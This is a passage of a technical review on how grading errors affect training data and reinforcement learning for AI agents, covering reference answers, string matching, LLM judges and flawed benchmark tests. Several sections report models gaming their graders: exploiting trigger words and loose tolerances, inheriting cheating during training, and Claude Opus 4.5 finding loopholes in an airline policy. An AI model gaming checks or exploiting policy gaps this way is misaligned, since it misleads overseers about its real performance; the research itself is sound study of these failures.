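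Judges are more accurate when they have a reference answer. Subramanian tested 14 decision models like Kev-4B on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct one of two responses. Without a reference, they were right in 66.6% to 84.6% of cases. With a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven reached 90.3% to 93.4%. The low precision on web tasks is therefore weak evidence about judges that only compare two answers.

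Even on short answers, though, a language model isn't always a better grader. Gupta and Joshi report a study on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based grader produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Some judges also accept responses with no content. In another study from the survey, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. Combining several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

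### When the reference answer is wrong

The stored answer can also be wrong. Suppose the person who wrote the orders question counted cancelled orders as returns and stored "14%". The grader then rejects every run that ends in the correct 12.5% and accepts any run that makes the same mistake. A better comparison rule doesn't help, and neither does an LLM judge that treats the stored answer as true.

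Error rates vary widely between datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL tasks, in which a model translates a question into a database query. These tasks are the closest to the orders example. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions were wrong. In another study in the survey, researchers collected a model's answers that had been graded as wrong, to use as training data. The grading was mistaken for 16.4% of them, because the references were incomplete or the grader had missed an equivalence.

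WebArena had similar problems and now has a corrected version, WebArena Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as a release with audited tasks and reference answers. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses both its corrected answers and its revised task wording, since an answer can also be wrong because the question doesn't ask for exactly what its author intended.

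Developers who sample many runs per task can find some of these errors with little extra work. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many trials at a task, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model. If all eight attempts at the orders question fail and six give 12.5%, the developer should check the stored answer before discarding the runs.

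## What do grading errors do to the training set and the trained model?

If a grader makes mistakes at random, a developer can replace the correct runs it rejects by sampling more, but the wrong runs it passes stay in the training set. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error in a filter for programming problems. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference to the trained model, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Letting in a quarter of the wrong solutions lowered its score by 1.6 percentage points. Mistakes that a grader repeats every time are worse, because they can remove whole tasks or kinds of answer from the data.

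### How many correct runs survive

Let $p$ be the share of runs that truly succeed, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, which is the share of wrong runs that it accepts. Of all runs, the filter keeps a share $pr$ that is correct and a share $(1-p)f$ that is wrong. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Precision depends on the agent as well as the grader, so the same grader produces a cleaner training set from a strong agent than from a weak one.

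Each run is both correct and kept with probability $pr$. If the errors are independent, the chance that a task keeps at least one correct run out of $k$ is

$$1 - (1 - pr)^k$$

This example uses a recall of 0.56, which Lù and colleagues measured for the hand-written rules of web benchmarks. The other inputs are assumptions: the filter accepts 5% of wrong runs, the developer samples eight runs per task, and the agent succeeds on 60% of attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one.

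| | Easy task ($p = 0.6$) | Hard task ($p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs kept, on average | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Wrong runs kept, on average | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Precision | 94% | 55% |
| Chance of keeping a correct run | 96% | 37% |
| The same chance if recall were 1 | 99.9% | 57% |

On the easy task, the false negatives hardly matter because other correct runs remain. On the hard task, they reduce the chance of keeping a correct run from 57% to 37%. Sampling 15 runs instead of eight would restore that chance to 57%, but precision would still be 55%.

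*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on repeated rounds of training in mathematics, derives the share of wrong solutions among accepted ones for a grader that accepts every correct solution. It also warns that sampling very many solutions per problem lets rare errors into the training set. If the agent can't solve a task, the chance that at least one wrong run passes is $1 - (1-f)^k$, where $f$ is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong run and $k$ is the number of attempts. With $f = 0.05$, that is 34% for eight attempts and 96% for 64. Keeping only one or two runs per task raises the share of wrong runs in the training set, because it removes extra correct runs from easy tasks but leaves the single wrong run from an unsolved one.

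### Random and systematic errors

The second formula assumes that the grader's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the result is correct, it doesn't depend on the task or on what the model wrote, and systematic otherwise. String matching follows fixed rules, so its errors are systematic. For example, a matcher that rejects "0.125" when the reference answer is "12.5%" will reject it every time.

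Suppose the reference answer to the orders question is "one in eight" and the agent always writes a percentage. Exact match then rejects every correct run, so $r$ is 0 for this task, whether the developer samples eight runs or 800.

Average recall does not show this problem. A grader with an average recall of 0.56 could accept 56% of the correct runs on every task, or all of them on 56% of tasks and none on the rest. If all the tasks were like the easy one above, the training set would contain a correct run for 96% of them in the first case and 56% in the second.

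*VerifierBench* (2026) found something close to the second case. It tests graders that language models write as programs for individual agent tasks. Some of these graders rejected every test run, and they accounted for 88% to 96% of all false rejections, depending on which model wrote the graders. In another batch, 68 to 75 of 222 graders rejected every run. These graders are generated programs, so the figures may not apply to string matching.

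Xu and colleagues had a model attempt each math problem eight times. Early in training, the rule-based grader marked all eight attempts wrong for 50% of the problems. When language models regraded the same attempts, that share fell to 35%. Filtering with the rule-based grader would therefore have dropped 15% of the problems even though the model had produced correct solutions to them.

A wrong reference answer is the extreme case. If "14%" is wrongly stored as the answer to the orders question, precision for that task is 0, and more sampling only adds wrong runs. Gupta and Joshi cite a reinforcement learning study that used a model's own mistakes as reference answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

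### What the student learns from the surviving runs

A filter can also distort the training set even if it keeps no wrong runs. Suppose half of the correct runs end in a bare "12.5%" and half in a full sentence, and the grader's recall is 0.9 for bare answers and 0.3 for sentences. Of all correct runs, the filter keeps $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ as bare answers and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ as sentences, so the correct runs it keeps are 75% bare answers and 25% sentences.

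A developer who checks the kept runs for mistakes will find none, but a student trained on this set sees three bare answers for every full-sentence answer, so it will tend to answer tersely. Terseness may be harmless or even welcome when the answer is a percentage. The imbalance is a bigger problem if the two types are different kinds of question, such as those with numeric answers and those that need a few words, because the student then gets only a third as much practice with the second kind.

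The imbalance grows if the developer repeats the cycle. Each round multiplies the ratio of bare answers to the other type by $0.9/0.3 = 3$. If each new student reproduces the proportions it was trained on, the kept set is 90% bare answers after the second round and 96% after the third.

Even a perfect filter over-represents easy tasks. It would keep six times as many runs of the easy task in the table as of the hard one. The gap widens if the grader rejects a larger share of correct answers on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. At those rates, the ratio would be about 12 to 1.

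Some evidence suggests that a lack of hard-to-grade questions affects the student. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on two sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, using the same kind of rule-based grader. One set had answers that are easy to check, such as plain numbers, and the other had answers that the grader often rejected by mistake. On 250 test problems with hard-to-check answers, the model trained on the easy-to-check set scored 53.0%, and the other scored 58.6% despite the many grading errors in its training. The two sets came from different collections, so other differences between them may have contributed.

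### Experiments with filtered training sets

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is the closest to an outcome filter. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4% of 470 test problems at the first attempt. They had this model write eight solutions to each of 1,500 other programming problems and used hidden tests to identify the correct ones. They then built training sets with different shares of correct solutions. Every set had 1,300 solutions and covered the same problems. The table gives the average gain over 23 repetitions of the training, next to the gain expected if it were proportional to the share of correct solutions.

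| Correct solutions in the training set | Gain on the test problems (points) | Gain if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | – |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The match is remarkably close. It suggests that the wrong solutions did little harm beyond taking the place of correct ones.

When Zhou and colleagues instead hid three quarters of each problem's correct solutions but kept the training set the same size, accuracy changed by −0.03 points (95% interval: −0.74 to 0.63). This suggests that rejecting correct solutions does little harm if a developer can easily generate more. A developer with only a few hundred successful runs of an expensive agent can't discard most of them and still fill the training set. The experiment also reduced recall equally on every problem, so it doesn't cover graders that reject every correct run on some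 tasks.

Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem added 1.6 points when solutions had to pass every test. The same increase had no detectable effect when the filter accepted solutions that passed at least half of the tests but not all.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote small video games. A lenient check tested whether the game engine could open each project. It accepted 887 of 888 attempts, although only 73 of them started without errors. Training on 67 projects that passed the lenient check barely changed the success rate on new kinds of game, from 8.8% to 8.6%. Training on 67 projects that started without errors raised it to 13.6%. Both experiments used complete programs as training examples, so the effects may differ in size for trajectories with many steps.

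*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 programming solutions that were correct, incorrect or randomly chosen. The model trained on correct solutions performed best, and its chance of solving a problem within five or ten attempts rose notably. But its success rate at the first attempt fell, though by less than with the other sets, so even accurate grading doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning on the accepted runs will help.

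False positives can also do damage later, during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models were fine-tuned on recorded runs, 1.2% of which cheated the grader. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the recorded runs by true success removed the inherited cheating.

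### Why reinforcement learning reacts differently

Most experiments on grading errors concern reinforcement learning, where the grader scores new attempts throughout training. Many use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each task and compares their rewards. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

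Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Of the eight attempts at the earlier orders question, five end in "12.5%", one in "0.125" and two in wrong numbers. Exact match gives the first five a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0, which produces advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. GRPO therefore penalizes the correct "0.125" as heavily as the wrong answers, whereas an outcome filter would only leave it out. Zhou and colleagues observed this effect when they replaced their filter with GRPO. False negatives produced a larger training signal than false positives and pushed the model away from solutions that had passed the tests. False negatives therefore probably do more harm in reinforcement learning than in one-time filtering.

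The reverse may be true of random false positives. Subtracting the group's mean removes the average reward for wrong answers, leaving a learning signal proportional to $r - f$. Gupta and Joshi explain that theory then predicts slower learning if $r - f$ is positive, none if it is 0, and collapse if it is negative. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, and 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

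An outcome filter makes no such subtraction. If 40% of its verdicts are reversed, it keeps 60% of the correct runs ($r = 0.6$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.4$). For an agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts, 31% of the kept runs would then be wrong, and the student would imitate them along with the rest.

Even with the subtraction, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to the rewards used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six tests was 48.4 with correct rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a small LLM judge had slightly higher recall but lower precision than a larger one, and the model trained with it did worse. There was only one training run per judge, so this doesn't establish that the false positives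 were the cause.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a grader that was correct except for one planted error at a time.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false negatives or false positives | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | Slower, because the model first had to drop the format |
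| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough to the right one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Collapsed to almost no correct answers |

When the grader systematically rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language detector failed.

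The two trigger words had different effects because they changed the models' behaviour in different ways. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced something like a program, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that 85.6% of answers were correct with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

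Egashira and colleagues graded numeric answers with tolerances of 10% and 100%, which are much looser than a developer would normally choose. Within about 50 steps, the models had learned to give rough answers, and the grader accepted nearly all of the wrong ones. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let in fewer wrong answers at the start but led to a worse final model, so a grader's initial error rate doesn't predict how much it will harm the trained model.

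A model can't adapt to the grader in this way when the developer filters only once, because all the runs exist before any of them are graded. The "python" error would let in only wrong runs that happened to contain the word. Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning are closer to reinforcement learning, since each new student has trained on the wrong runs that passed in the previous round.

### Exact match, containment and F1 as rewards

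In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B with three different rewards. The table shows how often its answers contained the reference answer on three sets of questions that require several facts.

| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 39.7% |
| Containment | 65.0% | 59.2% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
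| Token F1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 60.6% |

Training with exact match gave far worse results on two of the three sets, and strict scoring doesn't explain the gap. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent trained with exact match scored 29.0% by both exact match and containment, so the stricter rule didn't reject any answers that contained the correct one. This agent also wrote shorter responses during training. The agent trained with containment often gave long answers that included the right one among irrelevant information, as expected when extra words aren't penalized.

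Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters and three random seeds. After up to 180 training steps, the agents trained with an exact-match reward gave exactly matching answers to 27.1% of the test questions on average. Agents trained with two versions of the F1 reward reached 30.5% and 30.7%. The exact-match reward therefore led to the lowest exact-match score, and it came last with every seed.

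Jayadas and colleagues suggest this happened because exact matches are rare for such a small model. If all five attempts at a question receive a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. F1 still rewards attempts that share some words with the reference more than those that share none. They didn't test this explanation directly, and one of the exact-match runs caught up after longer training. They also cite an experiment with larger models in which F1 did worse than exact match because the agent stopped giving answers.

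A one-time filter has an equivalent problem, since a task with no accepted run drops out of the training set. Lowering the F1 threshold would bring some of these tasks back, but it would also admit wrong answers that share words with the reference. Fine-tuning would then give these answers the same weight as correct ones, whereas reinforcement learning gives them only partial credit, and a better attempt at the same question can still score higher.

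### When the answers change and the grader doesn't

A grader's recall can fall because the model has changed its style. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small model to answer questions from a few paragraphs of text, using rewards from SanSi, a judge that estimates whether an answer is right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then compared the trained model's answers with the references. Claude judged every exact match correct, so the recall of exact match is the percentage of answers that matched exactly divided by the percentage Claude judged correct.

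| | Judged correct | Exact match | Words per answer | Recall of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% | 32.5% | 2.6 | 88% |
| Trained with one pass | 37.5% | 9.6% | 5.5 | 26% |
| Trained with eight passes | 52.1% | 32.2% | 3.6 | 62% |

With one pass, the model was as accurate as before, but its answers were twice as long. An exact-match filter would have kept most of its correct answers from before training but discarded three quarters of those from after training.

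In the last row, training with eight passes raised the share of correct answers by 15 points, but it also led to answers such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". Someone measuring only exact match would have seen no improvement. A developer who repeats the filtering cycle therefore needs to remeasure recall for each new student and test that student with something other than the string match that selected its training data.

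### How much does correcting false negatives help?

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recheck answers that the rule-based grader had rejected, and used the combined verdicts of the grader and TinyV as rewards. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

For Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of this gain came from the test with hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xu and colleagues graded those three tests with rules, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

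They had also chosen training problems on which the rule-based grader was known to make mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary collection. Because GRPO penalizes correct answers that the grader rejects, part of the benefit came from removing a penalty that an outcome filter never imposes. The same recheck would give a filter more correct runs, most importantly from tasks that would otherwise have none.

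## Which valid solutions do reference-based filters reject?

Rechecking rejected answers with a language model, as Xu and colleagues did, recovers correct answers written in an unusual form, but not runs that solved the task in a way the reference doesn't allow for. How many such runs a filter discards depends on what it compares with the reference: the final answer, the end state of the environment, the sequence of actions, or the output's behaviour under tests.

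A check of only the final answer accepts any path. The agent in the orders example could use Python, SQL or a spreadsheet, and "12.5%" would pass each time. But when a task has several right answers and the developer stored only one, the check rejects the others. The other three comparisons can also reject a valid path.

| What the filter compares | Task | Reference | Valid run that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
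| Final answer | Name a customer who returned more than three orders | "Ortiz" | The agent answers "Novak", who returned five |
| End state | Book a meeting room for Thursday afternoon | A calendar with Room 2 booked at 14:00 | The agent books Room 2 at 15:00 |
| Sequence of actions | Find the share of orders returned | List the columns, count the orders, count the returns | The agent gets the same share from one SQL query |
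| Behaviour under tests | Make the program accept European dates | Tests that call a function named `parse_date` | The agent's code works, but its function has the name `read_date` |

If a task has $M$ equally good answers and the agent is equally likely to give any of them, a filter with one stored answer has a recall of $1/M$. With twelve customers like Ortiz, the filter keeps one correct run in twelve. An LLM judge does no better if it can only compare answers with the stored one. A short program that looks up the named customer in the table would accept all twelve answers.

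The filter rejects the room booking because it compares the whole calendar with one stored version. If it checked only for what the user requested, a room on Thursday afternoon, it would accept any suitable slot.

Some graders check for requirements that the task never mentioned. Anthropic reports that in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a task could ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for the script at one particular path. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some tasks in its own benchmark told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Agents that followed the instructions failed and those that ignored the target did better, so a filter with this grader would select for ignoring instructions.

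### Matching the sequence of actions

Let the reference be a list of tool calls $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and the agent's run a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$. *Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), defines three ways to compare them. Strict matching (EXACT) requires $n = m$ and $a_i = r_i$ for every $i$. In-order matching requires the run to contain all the reference calls in the same order, but allows other calls in between. Any-order matching requires all the reference calls in any order, and also allows extra calls.

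LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also offers a subset mode, in which the agent may skip calls in the reference but may not make any others.

The table applies these rules to six runs on the orders question. The reference calls are "list columns", "count orders" and "count returns", in that order.

| Run | Final answer | Strict | In order | Any order | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
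| Makes the reference calls | 12.5% | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Counts the returns before the orders | 12.5% | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| Tries a wrong column name, then makes the reference calls | 12.5% | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Skips "list columns" | 12.5% | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| Runs one SQL query | 12.5% | reject | reject | reject | reject |
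| Makes the reference calls, then divides wrongly | 14% | accept | accept | accept | accept |

Every rule rejects the SQL query and accepts the wrong answer, because none of them checks the result. Subset matching would even accept a run with no tool calls. Strict and subset matching also reject a run in which the agent recovered from a failed call, unless the reference contains the same failed call. So a developer who wants examples of corrected errors can't use either method.

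Strict matching rejects more valid solutions as tasks grow. ADK gives the example of an agent that issues five search queries whose order doesn't matter. Strict matching accepts only one of the 120 possible orders. Comparing the arguments of each call rejects still more solutions. When an agent writes Python, each argument is a whole script, so a different variable name breaks the match.

In ADK, each turn of a conversation scores 1 if the calls match the reference and 0 if they don't, and the final score is the average. A threshold of 1.0 therefore requires every turn to match. If the agent has a 10% chance per turn of taking a valid path that differs from the reference, only $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of faultless eight-turn conversations pass. ADK also matches strictly by default, so a developer who sets only a threshold gets the strictest rule.

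The stored calls often come from a single earlier run, so they include that run's quirks. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose from a large collection of tools. They counted a choice as correct only if it contained exactly the reference tools, which ToolBench had taken from recorded solutions. Some of these tools had no basis in the user's request, and others were near-duplicates.

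Zhou and colleagues therefore cleaned the references before using them. They kept a tool if its documentation shared a content word with the user's request. Llama-4-Maverick, a large language model, reviewed the rest and kept only tools whose function the request described in other words. This removes unnecessary tools from the reference, but an agent still fails if it picks an equally good tool that the reference doesn't include.

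Sometimes the order of tool calls does matter. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK* uses a refund agent that should look up the purchase, verify that the customer is eligible, and only then pay. If the agent stops checking eligibility, comparing its calls with the reference reveals the missing step, while checking only the end state would miss it whenever the customer is eligible.

For most tasks, though, Anthropic and Google advise against requiring fixed sequences. Anthropic found them too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee, so it recommends grading what the agent produced. For the same reason, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks.

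### The τ²-bench airline case

Checking outcomes can still reject valid solutions if the designer foresaw only one outcome. τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In its airline tasks, the agent must follow a policy that forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader counts a refusal of such requests as correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways the model got around this rule.

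One solution was to cancel the booking and make a new one with the dates the customer wanted. The other was to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin and then change the flights. The policy permits upgrades for every booking and flight changes for every class except basic economy. In some runs, the model mentioned the customer's distress in its reasoning, for example after a death in the family. The grader marked these runs as failures. Used as a filter, the same grader would discard them and accept only refusals for those requests.

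Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 70.1% to 87.8%. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. The original grader had therefore hidden the ten-point gap between the two models that appeared on the corrected tasks.

Whether the rejected runs were valid is debatable, and Anthropic has described them in different ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" but concedes that finding ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the route followed the letter of the policy but reached an outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

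Whether a filter should keep these runs depends on what the student should learn. Training on them may teach it to look for gaps in a policy's wording, which an airline might not want, while training only on the refusals may teach it to turn customers away when the written rules allow a paid alternative. No grader can settle this if the policy is unclear. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it ruled out every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

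### Tests that reject working code

Tests can also reject valid solutions. They run the code without comparing it to a stored solution, but whoever wrote them had a particular solution in mind.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the grader runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has solved the problem. The other checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else, and the grader rejects the run if any test in either set fails.

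OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 of these tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
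|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the implementation that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task was to add support for Python's type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses a different function name crashes as soon as the tests start. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all three. An agent that fixes only the described bug therefore fails.

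OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 75 tasks in the first two rows are 15% of all 500, so at least that share of the benchmark has these faults. If the same tests were used as a filter, they would discard working code on these tasks. Sampling more attempts would help only if some happened to match the hidden requirements.

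Some attempts may match the reference because the model has memorized the project's code. SWE-bench's projects are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A filter would keep this run and discard a sound solution that an agent worked out from the description. A model fine-tuned on the kept run would then learn to add a parameter for no visible reason.

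OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the faulty tests are too lenient rather than too strict, and engineers named tests that accept incomplete solutions as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. OpenAI says overly strict tests arise because programmers write tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. The same is presumably true of training tasks that developers collect from public code in this way. Some developers measure how many lines of a patch match an earlier one instead of running tests, as in the SERA pipeline for coding agents.

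### Relabelling a run with what it achieved

A run that fails its task may still be a good example of a different task. If the agent in the orders example filters for 2022 by mistake but correctly calculates 11%, the developer can keep the run and change the question to "What share of the orders placed in 2022 were returned?"

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, turned this idea into a training method called Hindsight Supervised Learning. They tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with Llama-3.2-1B as the student. After each run, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B listed every goal the agent had achieved, whether or not it had completed its assigned task. In one run, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it put a mug in the fridge instead, so the run became a demonstration of "put a mug in a fridge". Runs that achieved no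 goal were still discarded.

A relabelled run usually contains detours, because the agent was trying to do something else. The larger model therefore also marked each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and Li and colleagues masked the irrelevant actions from the loss. They then sampled runs in proportion to

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in the run and $n$ the number of relevant ones. A run with five relevant actions and no others has a weight of 5. Five irrelevant actions reduce this to 2.9. The factor $n$ favours longer tasks, which would otherwise be rare because agents achieve easy goals by accident more often than hard ones.

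The student trained on these runs alongside ordinary demonstrations. The table shows its success rates on new tasks in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, with 800 demonstrations and with the full set of more than 3,200.

| Training data | Familiar, 800 | Unfamiliar, 800 | Familiar, full | Unfamiliar, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| With the agent's own successful runs | – | – | 84.3% | 76.9% |
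| With failed runs, relabelled with the last goal achieved | 79.3% | 67.9% | 75.7% | 70.2% |
| With all achieved goals, without masking | 62.9% | 58.2% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| With all achieved goals and masking | 85.0% | 83.6% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The complete method helped a lot, and with 800 demonstrations it did better than training on the full set alone. Adding only the agent's own successful runs, as an outcome filter would, made little difference.

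The third row is the closest to simply rescuing the runs that a filter rejects. This approach helped when demonstrations were scarce, but with the full set the student did worse than with no relabelled runs. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent fails less often and so leaves less to relabel, which explains a smaller gain but not a loss. Most of the benefit seems to come from goals that the agent achieved along the way, including in successful runs. Masking mattered most when the agent was weak. With 800 demonstrations, the gain almost disappeared without it.

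Relabelling introduces its own errors. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled runs by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the others, the agent used the fridge to cool a tomato but didn't leave it there, and the model labelled the run as putting a cool tomato in the fridge. Relabelling also yields few examples of goals that agents rarely achieve by chance. Tasks that involved examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled runs, and a student trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded on only 55% of these tasks.

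The gains were much smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the score rose from 63.8 to 67.0. Each run ends with one purchase, so it can achieve only one goal. Questions with a single answer, like the one about orders, resemble WebShop more than ALFWorld in this respect.

### The case for strict references

Developers still have good reasons to use strict references. LangChain recommends matching tool calls when developers want checks that are fast, deterministic and free. A developer who disputes a rejection can also see which call or test caused it. Anthropic notes that an LLM judge costs more, may give different results between runs, and needs calibrating against human experts.

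Losing valid runs may also do little harm if enough others remain, as in the programming experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues. But a test that requires `get_annotation` may leave no valid runs, and a strict action sequence removes every run that uses a different tool. Strict matching is therefore easiest to justify when the order of actions is part of the task, as with refunds, and hardest when the reference records how one person or model happened to do it.

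### Repairs

Storing several references is the simplest fix and works well when there are few alternatives. It is impractical for five searches that can run in any order, because the developer would need 120 sequences. Checking only the constraint that matters is easier. For the refund agent, the filter can require the eligibility check to come before the payment and leave everything else unconstrained. ADK lets developers write such a rule in plain language for an LLM judge, and its documentation gives the example of calling a location tool before a weather tool. A few lines of code can check the same rule without a judge.

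State checks should test the conditions in the request rather than compare the whole environment to a snapshot. The filter must also check for unwanted changes, since an agent that books the right room but deletes three other meetings would otherwise pass.

Broader tests accept any code that behaves correctly, whatever names it uses. If the tests need a particular function name or file path, the developer can put it in the task description. Loosening tests without adding new ones can let incomplete solutions through. Fixing tests is also slow. OpenAI had three experts review each candidate task before it released SWE-bench Verified, and many faults remained.

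OpenAI used AI agents to speed up the search for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic screen of the tasks, tests and models' attempts flagged 286 tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, while engineers who reviewed the same 286 counted 249. The agents were more cautious than the engineers, but they found most of the faults.

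A developer who can't do an audit can still read a random sample of the rejected runs. If a reviewer reads 30 and finds no valid solution, valid solutions probably make up less than 10% of all rejected runs (with 95% confidence). A random sample can easily miss a handful of tasks on which the filter rejects every run, so the reviewer should also read a few runs from each task that has no accepted run.

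## How does a filter decide that an error was corrected?

An outcome filter ignores any mistakes a run made before reaching the right answer, while an error-correction filter examines the steps. In most versions, a program searches each observation for signs of an error, such as a Python exception, and then checks whether a later step fixed it. Published rules differ on what counts as a correction and how soon it must come. Rules based on error messages miss mistakes that don't produce one, and such mistakes are common in data analysis.

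### The algorithm

1. Detect: mark each step that contains an error.
2. Set a window: allow the correction to come only in the next step, or in any later one.
3. Test: check whether a step in the window corrects the error.
4. Decide: keep the run, drop it, or label it (for example, as a recovery).

Let $T$ be the number of steps in the run, $w$ the length of the window, and $c(t,u) = 1$ if step $u$ passes the test as a correction of the error in step $t$. That error counts as corrected if

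$$\max_{t < u \le \min(t+w,\,T)} c(t,u) = 1$$

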